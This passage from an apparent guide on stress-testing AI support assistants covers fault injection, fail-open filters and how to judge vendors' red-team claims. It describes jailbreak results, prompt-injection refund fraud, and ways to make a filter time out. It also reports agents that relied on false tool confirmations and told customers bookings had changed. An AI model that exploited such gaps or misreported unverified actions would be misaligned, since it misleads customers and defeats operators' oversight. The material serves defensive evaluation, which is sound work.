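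| Failed safety filter | Make the filter time out or return an error | Emails reach the model unchecked |

Engineers also need to tell injected faults from real ones. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and labels each affected step in the log. Without such labels, engineers might mistake a real outage for part of the experiment and ignore it.

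Basiri and colleagues recommend starting with the causes of past outages. They cite a study in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. A retailer with a new assistant has had few outages of its own, but it can learn from other people's. The faults in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) follow the pattern of incidents found in 1,774 software repositories, and may be permanent, brief or intermittent. This is better than guessing, but repositories contain only the incidents that somebody noticed and wrote down, so errors that are hard to notice are probably under-represented.

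### Why uptime is a poor steady state

For Netflix, the number of streams started is a good measure of whether the service is working, because people can't watch when it is badly broken. But a language model can still write fluent replies when something is badly wrong, so a service can stay up all day while its answers get worse.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers intended for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. A second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes made the model skip the most likely next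 word fragment.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. The average was 0.8%, but the problem affected users unevenly, because after one request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

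Quality fell again in spring 2026, this time because of changes Anthropic made deliberately. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default setting for how long the model thinks, a new instruction to keep replies short, and an attempt to save time by clearing old reasoning from idle sessions. A bug in the third change cleared the reasoning at every later turn, which made the model forgetful. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic took over a week to find it. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction about short replies, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. An experiment that injects outages would have missed both problems. The retailer could easily cause a similar problem by editing the instructions it gives the model.

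Public reliability figures don't help much here. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, gave no cause when first posted. According to the same page, OpenAI reports availability across all models, customer tiers and types of error, so an individual customer's experience may differ.

Complaints are also hard to interpret. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) cites the testing company Ookla's count of days when US users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot. Ookla counted six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 a year later, 39 of them for Claude. But it defined "usual" as each service's median over the whole period, and Claude's median was low because it had almost no reports in early 2025. Much of the increase may come from growth in the number of Claude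 users.

The retailer should add some measures of quality to its steady state:

- how often the assistant gives the right answer to test emails that staff send through the live system every hour
- how often it pays eligible refunds and refuses ineligible ones
- how often a clerk reverses its decision
- what share of emails have a recorded filter verdict
- which model, and which version of the refund policy, it used for each reply

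Even these measures miss small problems. If staff send 200 test emails a day, a fault in 0.8% of requests will affect one or two of them, and nobody is likely to notice. At 16% of requests, it would affect about 32.

### What researchers found when they broke agents' tools

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Of its 1,280 runs, 320 compared different faults, with 80 runs for each fault. Agents completed 98.75% of tasks when the only faults were time-outs, 97.5% with truncated responses and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the gap between time-outs and rate limits is only four runs, which could easily be chance.

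A larger study, Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), suggests that whether the agent gets an error message matters a great deal. It ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, for 1,920 trials in all. In most trials, one tool call returned either an error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20% to 60% off. Another model, which wasn't told whether there was a fault, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

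Agents reacted to 91.3% of the explicit errors but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when a value was wrong, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before acting, noticed fewer faults than similar models without that step.

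Kraishan's results also show why a control group is necessary. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so an engineer who ran a task once with a fault and once without could blame the fault for a difference that would have occurred anyway. Against that baseline, only removing a tool clearly made agents less likely to finish in the expected state.

Repairs that work for faults that produce an error, such as time-outs, may do nothing for faults that don't, such as out-of-date data. Mazumder (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded agents' real tool responses, replayed them with one fault added, and then tested repairs against the same fault. For the weakest of five agents, automatic retries raised the success rate after time-outs from as little as 30% to 100%. When the data was out of date, the agent succeeded in only three or four cases out of ten, whichever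 repair was used. This is unsurprising, since a retry usually returns the same outdated record.

A tool can also report success when it has done nothing. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline's booking tool that confirmed changes it hadn't made. Across 141 runs with five models, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101, for instance by telling the customer that the flight had changed. GPT-5.6 Luna relied on it in one of its 29 runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all 30. So even if the retailer's main model handles a fault well, its backup model may not.

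The agent had seen the unchanged booking before it relied on the confirmation in only 17 of those 101 runs. It saw the booking afterwards in 27 and never looked in 57. Most of these agents needed to check the record rather than reason better about it. When the researchers removed a cue that encouraged agents to read the booking again, the number that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 out of 115 to all 115. A specific prompt to re-read the record may work better than a general instruction to check every result, which Kraishan found made no difference, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

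### Fail open or fail closed

When the retailer's input filter stops responding, the surrounding software can either fail open and pass each email to the model unchecked, or fail closed and hold it.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Gets a reply as usual | Waits for a clerk |
| Thief | Reaches the model unchecked | Waits for a clerk |
| What staff see | Possibly nothing | A growing queue |
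| What an attacker gains by breaking the filter | A way past it | A way to disrupt the service |

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compared fail-open and fail-closed software in a related case. Xu took actions that language models had proposed, such as updating a support ticket, and ran them through several versions of the same software with missing or outdated permissions. The fail-open version carried out all 100 unauthorised actions and the fail-closed version carried out none. This mostly confirms that the code followed its rule, since the fail-closed version was written to refuse such actions. A more useful finding is that refusing did not slow the software, as both versions completed about 319 actions a second on Linux.

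Xu's fullest version also recorded each action before starting it, checked what had happened after a crash, and marked an action complete only if there was a saved record. These safeguards slowed it to about one-seventh of the fail-open version's speed, and when Xu made the record-keeping fail, it left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

The retailer may still want those safeguards for refunds, because an assistant that loses the refund tool's reply may pay twice. Xu tested this kind of fault by letting an action succeed and then losing or delaying the confirmation. The simpler versions repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full version never did. The retailer can prevent double payments by giving each refund its own number and having the payment system refuse any number it has already paid. The assistant also has to look up the refund in the payment log, because it otherwise wouldn't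 know whether the first payment had gone through. When Xu kept the protection against repeats but removed the check after a failure, the outcome stayed uncertain in every completed trial.

### An experiment on the support assistant

Suppose the retailer believes that its input filter, which looks for signs of fraud, fails closed. The assistant receives 600 emails an hour, and three clerks can each handle 20 an hour. The plan and results below are invented.

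| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Steady state | Every email has a filter verdict before the model reads it. The assistant handles at least 95% of test emails correctly, and customers get a reply within an hour. |
| Fault | The filter stops responding, so every request to it times out after two seconds. |
| Prediction | The steady state survives. The software holds every email for a clerk, and the clerks reply within an hour. |
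| Where | First on a copy, with 1,000 old emails under invented names. Then on 5% of live emails for two hours, with another 5% as the control group. |
| Limit on damage | Refunds in the live experimental group wait an hour before any money moves, so staff can cancel them. |
| Stop rule | An engineer ends the live experiment if one email reaches the model without a verdict, a customer waits more than an hour, or a real outage begins. |

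On the copy, the software held 880 of the 1,000 emails and passed the other 120 to the model unchecked. All 120 were follow-ups to earlier conversations. Separate code handled follow-ups and treated a missing verdict as "no threat found". The assistant answered all 120 promptly and fluently, so a dashboard showing only uptime and reply times would have shown no problem.

The engineers routed all emails through a single piece of code that holds any email without a verdict. In case they had overlooked another route, they also changed the refund tool so that it pays only if the request includes a verdict. When they repeated the experiment, no email got through. The variety of emails in that second run matters more than their number, because ordinary code treats every follow-up the same way. Testing a thousand more follow-ups would add little, but testing an email with an attachment might reveal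 another route.

The live experiment then went as predicted. The software held all 60 emails in the experimental group, and clerks answered each one within 40 minutes. However, this doesn't show that the retailer could survive a complete failure of the filter. The clerks received 30 extra emails an hour and could handle 60. In a complete failure they would receive 600 an hour, and the queue would grow by 540 an hour. Keeping the experimental group small protected customers, but it also meant the experiment couldn't reveal this overload. According to O'Reilly's chapter, the experiments that inspire the most confidence are also the riskiest, because they affect all live traffic.

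The retailer could deal with the overload by letting the assistant answer general questions during an outage, without access to order records or the refund tool. Clerks would then handle only the emails that require those. Engineers can test this on the copy with a full load of 600 emails an hour. They should then repeat the experiment every month and after any change to the filter, the model or the code around them.

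### Faults that nobody thought of

The engineers in this example tested what happens when the filter stops responding. But after a bad update, a filter might respond instantly and label every email safe. Both repairs would let them all through, because every email would have a verdict. An hourly test email containing a known attack would catch this fault, but only if someone had thought to set up that test.

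Faults can also occur together. The eight faults in the earlier table make 28 pairs, and each pair might have an effect that neither fault has alone. A two-hour experiment also covers only about 0.02% of a year, so it is unlikely to reveal a program that runs out of memory after three weeks or a queue that fails in the Christmas rush.

### Chance faults and deliberate attackers

Suppose 0.5% of filter calls fail open at random. An honest customer sends one or two emails and gains nothing if one goes unchecked. An attacker who sends 200 has a 63% chance of at least one unfiltered call, by the formula for repeated attempts. To get a refund, the unfiltered email must still fool the model. If one in ten does, the attacker has about a 10% chance of getting a refund through this gap.

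Real faults tend to cluster, which helps an attacker who notices the pattern. The same 0.5% average could consist of a 4.1% failure rate for the tenth of calls made at the busiest times and 0.1% for the rest. Fifty emails sent at the busiest times would then have an 88% chance of at least one unfiltered call. An attacker who discovers that very long emails make the filter time out can cause the fault deliberately. An ordinary chaos experiment measures what happens when a fault occurs, but not how often someone could make it occur.

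Security chaos engineering is a partial answer. Engineers make security controls fail on purpose, then check whether the remaining controls prevent or detect an attack. For example, they might switch off the input filter on the copy and send 50 fraudulent emails that it normally blocks. Suppose the model tries to refund 15 of them. If each refund is $200, a daily limit of $2,000 should stop the refund tool after ten, and the fraud team should receive an alert. If the tool pays all 15, or no alert arrives, the retailer has found a second broken safeguard that it might otherwise have discovered during a real theft.

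This approach suits rare failures because engineers don't have to wait for the filter to break. An ordinary penetration test might miss the faulty daily limit, since a working filter would stop most of the emails before they reached it. But the engineers still choose which control fails and which attacks to send. If they reuse old emails, they learn little about an adaptive attacker, who would write new ones for the weakened system.

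In a similar test, Xu deliberately altered saved records. The version of the software that sealed its records detected all 89 of the changes that could be checked, while a version without seals detected none. Xu cautions that this doesn't establish protection against an attacker who has the sealing key, since that attacker could alter a record and seal it again.

Many attacks on AI systems also succeed without any control breaking down. The emails that won nine refunds in the retailer's penetration test got past filters that were working normally, so an experiment that switches those filters off would not show how to fool them. The retailer could combine the two methods by giving its penetration testers a day on the copy with the filters switched off. The testers would write new attacks for the weakened assistant, and engineers would check whether the refund limit and the fraud team's alerts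 still worked.

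## Judging whether a published claim rests on real testing

So far the retailer has designed its own tests and read its own logs, but most buyers can do neither. Suppose the retailer now wants to replace its support assistant with a vendor's product, and the vendor claims on its website that independent experts have "rigorously red-teamed" it. The retailer must decide how far to rely on that claim, using the website and whatever the vendor provides on request.

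### Seven questions to ask, in order

The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one can make the later ones pointless. For example, if the testers attacked a release the vendor no longer sells, it hardly matters how well the vendor repaired it.

| Question | Good answer | Weak answer | What a refusal suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What did the testers attack, and do customers get the same thing? | Release, model version, filters, tools and dates, with a list of changes since | The product's name, or "our platform" | The vendor doesn't know, or the tested version is out of date |
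| 2. Who tested, who paid, and who could edit the report? | A named firm that confirms the work and the final wording | "Independent experts" | The vendor's own staff may have done the test |
| 3. What would have counted as failure? | A rule written before the first attack | "No critical issues", with no definition of critical | Nobody wrote a rule |
| 4. What did the testers find? | Attempts, successes and distinct methods | A single percentage, or "minor findings" | Normal caution if it covers attack details; an embarrassing number if it covers totals |
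| 5. What did the vendor change? | A repair, or an openly accepted risk, for each finding | "All findings addressed", which can include decisions to do nothing | Some flaws are still open |
| 6. What did anyone retest? | New attacks on the release now on sale | Replays of the original attacks | Nobody retested, or the retest failed |
| 7. What may the reviewer see? | The full report under a confidentiality agreement, and a call with the testers | A summary letter | The report may not support the claim |

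A vendor that kept an evidence record can answer most of these questions in an afternoon. The reviewer should ask in writing and request documents, since a vendor can easily say it retested when it didn't. They should also check at least one answer with someone other than the vendor, for instance by phoning the testing firm on a number from the firm's own website.

If the vendor offers a trial account and consents to a test, the retailer can also run the emails from its own regression suite through the product. One undeserved refund would show that the product has at least one serious flaw. A clean result would be only weak evidence that the product is secure, as with any replay of old attacks on a new model.

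### Who controls the report

The vendor nearly always pays for the test, so rejecting every paid test would exclude almost all the evidence. Reviewers can judge a test better by asking who controlled its scope, its stopping date, the wording of the report and the permission to publish it.

Testing firms commonly show the vendor a draft report so that it can correct factual mistakes, but the vendor can also use this review to argue a "high" severity rating down to "medium" or get a finding removed. A reviewer can ask the firm, rather than the vendor, whether the final report contains every finding from the first draft and what happened to any that are missing. If the firm's contract forbids it to answer, the vendor had more control over the report than the word "independent" implies.

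A long relationship between tester and client can both help and harm the testing. Four private firms tested the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that such firms have worked on several launches, so they know OpenAI's policies and have refined their attacks. They presumably also want to be hired for the next launch, which could make them more lenient. Both effects are probably real, and an outsider can't tell which is larger.

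Independent testers aren't always the strongest attackers. The four outside firms received feedback about which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which ordinary users don't get, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which also had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits, and OpenAI then added protections. These jailbreaks may not have met the criteria applied to the outside firms, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a vendor should have its system tested both by insiders, who know where to attack, and by outsiders, whose report the vendor can't rewrite.

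Government testers have less financial reason to be lenient, but they still depend on the developer for access. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI supplied the forbidden requests and the version of the model to be tested. OpenAI has since promised to review its approach to third-party testing, including how it agrees on the scope and handles requests for lowered safeguards.

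### Fabricated, mislabelled, weak or undisclosed

A reviewer who gets poor answers may suspect fraud, but there are three more ordinary explanations, and each calls for a different response.

A test is fabricated if it never happened or someone invented its results. Alleging fabrication is serious and requires positive evidence, not just missing information. Examples of such evidence are a testing firm that has never heard of the vendor, or attack logs dated before the tested release existed.

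A mislabelled test is real testing presented as a different kind of test. A reviewer can usually recognize a vulnerability scan sold as a penetration test because the report lists missing patches and never describes anyone trying to reach a goal. If a vendor claims adaptive red teaming but its log has the same prompts in the same order whatever the model replied, the testers replayed old attacks. The reviewer can still use the results as evidence about what was actually tested.

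A weak test is a real test whose testers lacked skill, access or time. One tester who spends a day emailing the assistant to try to get a refund is running a penetration test, but a day is too short to rule out an attack by a patient thief. The reviewer should compare the testers' skill, access and time with those of the attacker the retailer fears, and pay for more testing if the testers fall short.

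An undisclosed test could be any of these, or it could be excellent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of HubSpot's Breeze, a tool businesses use to build AI agents. HubSpot says PacketLabs did a penetration test, but Staufer and colleagues found no public account of the method or the results. The lack of a public account is not evidence that the test was poor, and a prospective customer can ask HubSpot for the report.

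A vendor's silence about its testing should count less against it the more often serious vendors are silent too. Suppose half of all vendors have tested seriously, and 80% of those and 95% of the others publish only a slogan. A slogan then lowers the chance that a vendor is serious from 50% to about 46%. If a reviewer instead asks to read the test report in confidence, and 20% of the serious vendors and 80% of the others refuse, a refusal lowers the chance from 50% to 20%. These percentages are invented, but it is plausible that a refusal is much stronger evidence than public silence, because secrecy towards the public has innocent explanations that mostly don't apply to a customer who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

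### How much developers disclose

The Agent Index suggests that developers normally publish little about their safety testing. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used AI agents as of the end of 2025 and found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. They could document third-party testing for only three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Eighteen had a bug bounty or some other programme for reporting flaws.

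Only four agents had a system card about the agent itself. The others relied at best on tests of the underlying model, which leave out the tools, memory and instructions that let an agent pay refunds. Products for businesses, the kind the retailer would buy, were the least documented. Staufer and colleagues found no information on 66% of the safety items they looked for in those products, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

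These figures measure what the public can read. The researchers relied on public documents and correspondence with companies and ran no tests themselves. They marked an item "none found" when they saw no information and "none" only when absence was confirmed. Readers of the headline numbers can easily miss this distinction. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and four offered substantive comments. A vendor that shows its full penetration test to any customer who signs a confidentiality agreement could still appear in the Index as having disclosed nothing.

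Staufer and colleagues suspect a mild form of "safety-washing", in which companies publish broad principles and choose which evidence to show. They point out that nine agents had published capability scores but often lacked safety results. This pattern fits their suspicion, though a company might also withhold safety results for fear of helping attackers.

A long report may not contain evidence that supports its conclusion. None of the three model reports that Reed and colleagues graded stated concretely what result would have changed the developer's mind. The third question in the procedure is therefore worth asking even when a vendor sends a long report.

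### What certificates and attestations cover

Certificates are much easier to find than test results. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents, but internal safety results for only five. Vendors often answer questions about adversarial testing with a certificate, so the reviewer needs to know what the auditor examined.

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's internal controls over matters such as security, availability and privacy. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year. SOC 2 is an attestation, meaning an auditor's signed opinion, so "SOC 2 certified" is a loose description.

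ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside body certifies that the organisation has the required policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures. The certificate applies to a stated scope, which may be a single department or group of products.

A SOC 2 auditor may check that the vendor commissions a yearly penetration test and tracks the findings. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor may check that the vendor has a procedure for testing its AI systems and follows it. Neither tries to trick the assistant into paying a refund. The vendor could satisfy both auditors even if its assistant paid refunds in response to one in ten deceptive emails, because staff would still have reviewed logins, approved changes and filed the test report on time.

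| Document | What someone examined | What it tells the retailer about undeserved refunds |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of the controls on one date | Almost nothing |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the controls worked over a period | Whether the vendor is likely to log attacks and track repairs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages AI | Whether the vendor has a procedure for testing |
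| Penetration test report | Attempts to win a refund | How many attempts worked, and how |

The first three have some value to a reviewer. A vendor with well-audited change records can say exactly which release the testers attacked and what has changed since. A disorganised vendor may be unable to do this honestly.

The reviewer should read the SOC 2 report, not just look for the logo. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* recommends asking whether the report covers the service the customer depends on, when the observation period ended, what has changed since, and how independent the auditor was. It also advises customers to be curious about results that look too clean, such as no incidents at any of several hundred companies.

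The article responds to allegations against Delve, which sells compliance software. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports an anonymous whistleblower's claims that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that controls were marked effective despite missing evidence. Delve denies the claims. It says that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for the opinions, and that the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. The allegations are unproven, and according to Mondaq, such practices are probably not the norm. A customer can still check for this problem by comparing the date of the auditor's opinion with the end of the observation period, and by asking the audit firm to confirm that it signed the opinion.

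### GPT-5.5 and the repair that nobody outside verified

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of the cyber safeguards by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Expert testers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which drew out forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided, including in long tasks where the model used tools.

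OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The Institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same sequence from the Institute's side, so the tester and the developer agree on the main facts.

OpenAI answers most of the seven questions well. It named an outside tester, reported an unflattering result, said how much effort was involved and disclosed that the repair had changed the system. A developer that wanted to look good could truthfully have written only that its safeguards had been tested by a government institute and that it had acted on the findings.

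The sixth question gets a weak answer, because the outside retest did not test the right thing. The system card also reports that the safeguards at launch blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate campaigns by outside red teams. That result does not supply the missing verification, because it covers only attacks the testers had already found in those campaigns, which the card lists separately from the Institute's test.

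A fair reading is that strong testers broke an earlier version in six hours, that OpenAI then changed it, and that at launch no outsider had confirmed whether the change worked, though it may have worked very well. The six hours also can't be compared with the thousand hours of bounty hunting that produced no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, because the testers, safeguards and access all differed.

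A business choosing GPT-5.5 at the time should have asked what the configuration problem was, whether the Institute had since tried again, and what the result was. A customer of a later OpenAI model should ask whether the Institute has tried again with that model, and what the result was.

The same system card shows why a reviewer should check version names line by line. Its section on AI self-improvement opens by ruling out a high level of capability for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the previous model, although the results that follow include GPT-5.5. The opening sentence is probably left over from an earlier card, but read literally, it does not apply to GPT-5.5, the model this card describes.

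### What a 91.5% refusal rate supports

Two days before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gave little detail about the test set, but the system card provided more, as OpenAI had promised.

According to the card, attacking models, including OpenAI's automated red-teaming program GPT-Red, wrote the prompts, and OpenAI then kept the set fixed. OpenAI ran the prompts on Astra alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public product. The 95% confidence interval runs from 88.4% to 94.4%. That width suggests a set of roughly 350 prompts, in which case Astra gave unsafe help about 30 times.

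The comparison with the older model is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI had told the attackers to jailbreak earlier GPT models. The new model may well be better, but the older one was bound to score low on those attacks. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that the older models' low rates are expected and don't represent ordinary use, but the announcement gave the two percentages without that warning.

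Astra's training could also have inflated its score. OpenAI trained the model to resist attacks, partly with prompts from attacking models, so OpenAI sensibly took half the test prompts from an attacker it hadn't used for training. But the combined rate of 91.5% doesn't show how Astra did on each half. Astra could have refused every prompt from the familiar attackers and only 83% from the unfamiliar one, so the reviewer should ask for the two rates separately.

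The figure could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers would achieve. The public product has further safeguards, which should stop some of the attacks that got past the model. But a real attacker can revise a failed prompt, whereas the test used a fixed set. Someone who picked ten prompts at random from that set would have about a 59% chance of getting unsafe help from the unprotected model at least once, though perhaps not with the request they cared about.

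Other results in the card are more informative about determined attackers. OpenAI also tested Astra with attackers that adapted over a conversation, which it had likewise kept out of training, and reports an improvement over earlier models. Gray Swan tested a different kind of attack, prompt injection, with the safeguards on. Its attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of cyber jailbreak prompts, but that is a separate measurement and the matching figures are a coincidence.

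Who writes the questions also seems to matter. Without the extra safeguards, Astra refused 97.3% and 98.2% of requests on OpenAI's two sets of biological jailbreaks. In a separate test by SecureBio, an outside group, Astra had the safeguards on and refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio may disagree with OpenAI's policy about which requests should be refused, so its lower figure doesn't disprove OpenAI's higher ones. Astra also allowed slightly fewer harmless requests than Sol in SecureBio's test, 95.3% against 99%, so some of its improvement came with more refusals for honest users.

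The 91.5% therefore supports only the claim that a fixed set of cyber attacks aimed at older models rarely works on Astra itself. Together with the adaptive test and the outside results, it is decent evidence that Astra is harder to jailbreak than Sol, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust" and gives no percentage for jailbreaks, which fits the evidence better than the 32-point gap in the earlier announcement.

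OpenAI disclosed a good deal here, including the interval, the purpose of the prompts, the missing safeguards and the jailbreaks its own searches found. The card also has a dated list of changes. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. A reviewer should note the date of the version they read, because a published number can change after the purchase.

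### Legal action over unsupported claims

A company that can't support a claim about its testing may face action from a regulator. In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a complaint against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software. One of the company's claims was that its anti-spoofing technology made it impossible to fool the system with a photo or video. The FTC alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for this.

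The FTC's allegation concerned the company's support for its claim, so it didn't depend on anyone fooling the software with a photo. "Can't be fooled" also requires far more support than "resisted 300 photographs in our test". A vendor's lawyer should therefore ask the reviewer's questions before the marketing department publishes the claim.

The FTC's complaint also alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for its claims that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The company had said that it trained the software on millions of faces. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* reports the FTC's allegation that IntelliVision used images of about 100,000 people and then generated variants of them. A reviewer should look for similar near-copies among the attempts in a security test.

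IntelliVision settled with the FTC, and the final order, issued in January 2025, forbids it to misrepresent how accurate its software is or how well it detects spoofing. The company also can't claim that its software is effective or unbiased without "competent and reliable testing", a phrase quoted in Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024). Because the case was settled, no court found the allegations true, and the order binds only IntelliVision. Other companies can still infer that the FTC expects them to test a claim before they advertise it.

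Shareholders can also sue over what a company says about its AI. Law360's *AI Governance Tips For Avoiding Securities Suits* discusses a California class action against Upstart, a lending platform. The case concerns Upstart's statements about its technology rather than a claim of adversarial testing, but a listed company that exaggerated a red-team result could face a similar argument from investors who relied on the claim.

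These cases don't depend on a legal duty to test. The retailer's vendor may have no duty to red-team its assistant and still get into trouble for falsely saying that it did.

### Two vendor statements, graded

Two vendors offer the retailer a support assistant that can issue refunds. The vendors, their statements and the testing firm are invented. Vendor A's website reads:

> Our assistant is SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certified. Independent experts have red-teamed it extensively and found no critical vulnerabilities. It blocks 99.2% of prompt-injection attacks.

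Vendor B's reads:

> In September 2026, we paid Tallow Lane Security to attack release 7.1 for 200 hours, with every filter and the refund tool switched on. We had agreed beforehand that any refund on an ineligible order would count as a failure. The testers sent 2,100 emails and obtained 14 such refunds using three methods. We blocked two of the methods in release 7.2, and neither worked when the testers attacked that release for 40 hours. The third still works, so we advise customers to limit refunds to $50. Customers may read the full report in confidence. We now sell release 7.3, which uses a newer model.

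| Question | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What was tested? | Weak: no release or date | Mixed: an exact release, but the one on sale has a different model |
| 2. Who tested, paid and edited? | Weak: nobody to phone | Good on who tested and paid; silent on editing |
| 3. What counted as failure? | Weak: "critical" could mean anything | Good: a rule agreed in advance |
| 4. What did they find? | Weak: a percentage with no total or method | Good: attempts, successes and methods |
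| 5. What changed? | No answer | Good: two repairs and one open flaw |
| 6. What was retested? | No answer | Good for 7.2; nothing for 7.3 |
| 7. What may the reviewer see? | No answer | Good: the full report |

Vendor A's percentage is less useful to the retailer than Vendor B's 14 refunds, although it looks better. It could come from a replay of old attacks on somebody else's product. Even taken at face value, it would mean that a thief who sends 100 emails has about a 55% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The certificates don't help answer any of the first six questions.

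None of this shows that Vendor A tested badly, and nobody has yet asked it for more evidence. The reviewer should send it the seven questions and request the red-team report in confidence. If the report describes 300 hours of adaptive attacks on the current release, with a clear rule for what counts as failure and a proper retest, then Vendor A has the stronger evidence of the two and its website just described it poorly. If Vendor A replies that the report is secret and that the certificates are enough, the retailer should treat the assistant as untested and keep a clerk approving every refund.

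Vendor B openly discloses the main weakness in its claim, which is that release 7.3 has a new model. The 14 refunds, the repairs and the retest all relate to a version the retailer can't buy. Before signing, the retailer should ask for at least 40 more hours of testing on 7.3, with the testers free to use any method, and for the firm to confirm that the vendor didn't remove any findings from the firm's report. The $50 limit also needs a daily cap, since a thief who knows the third method could otherwise collect $50 repeatedly.
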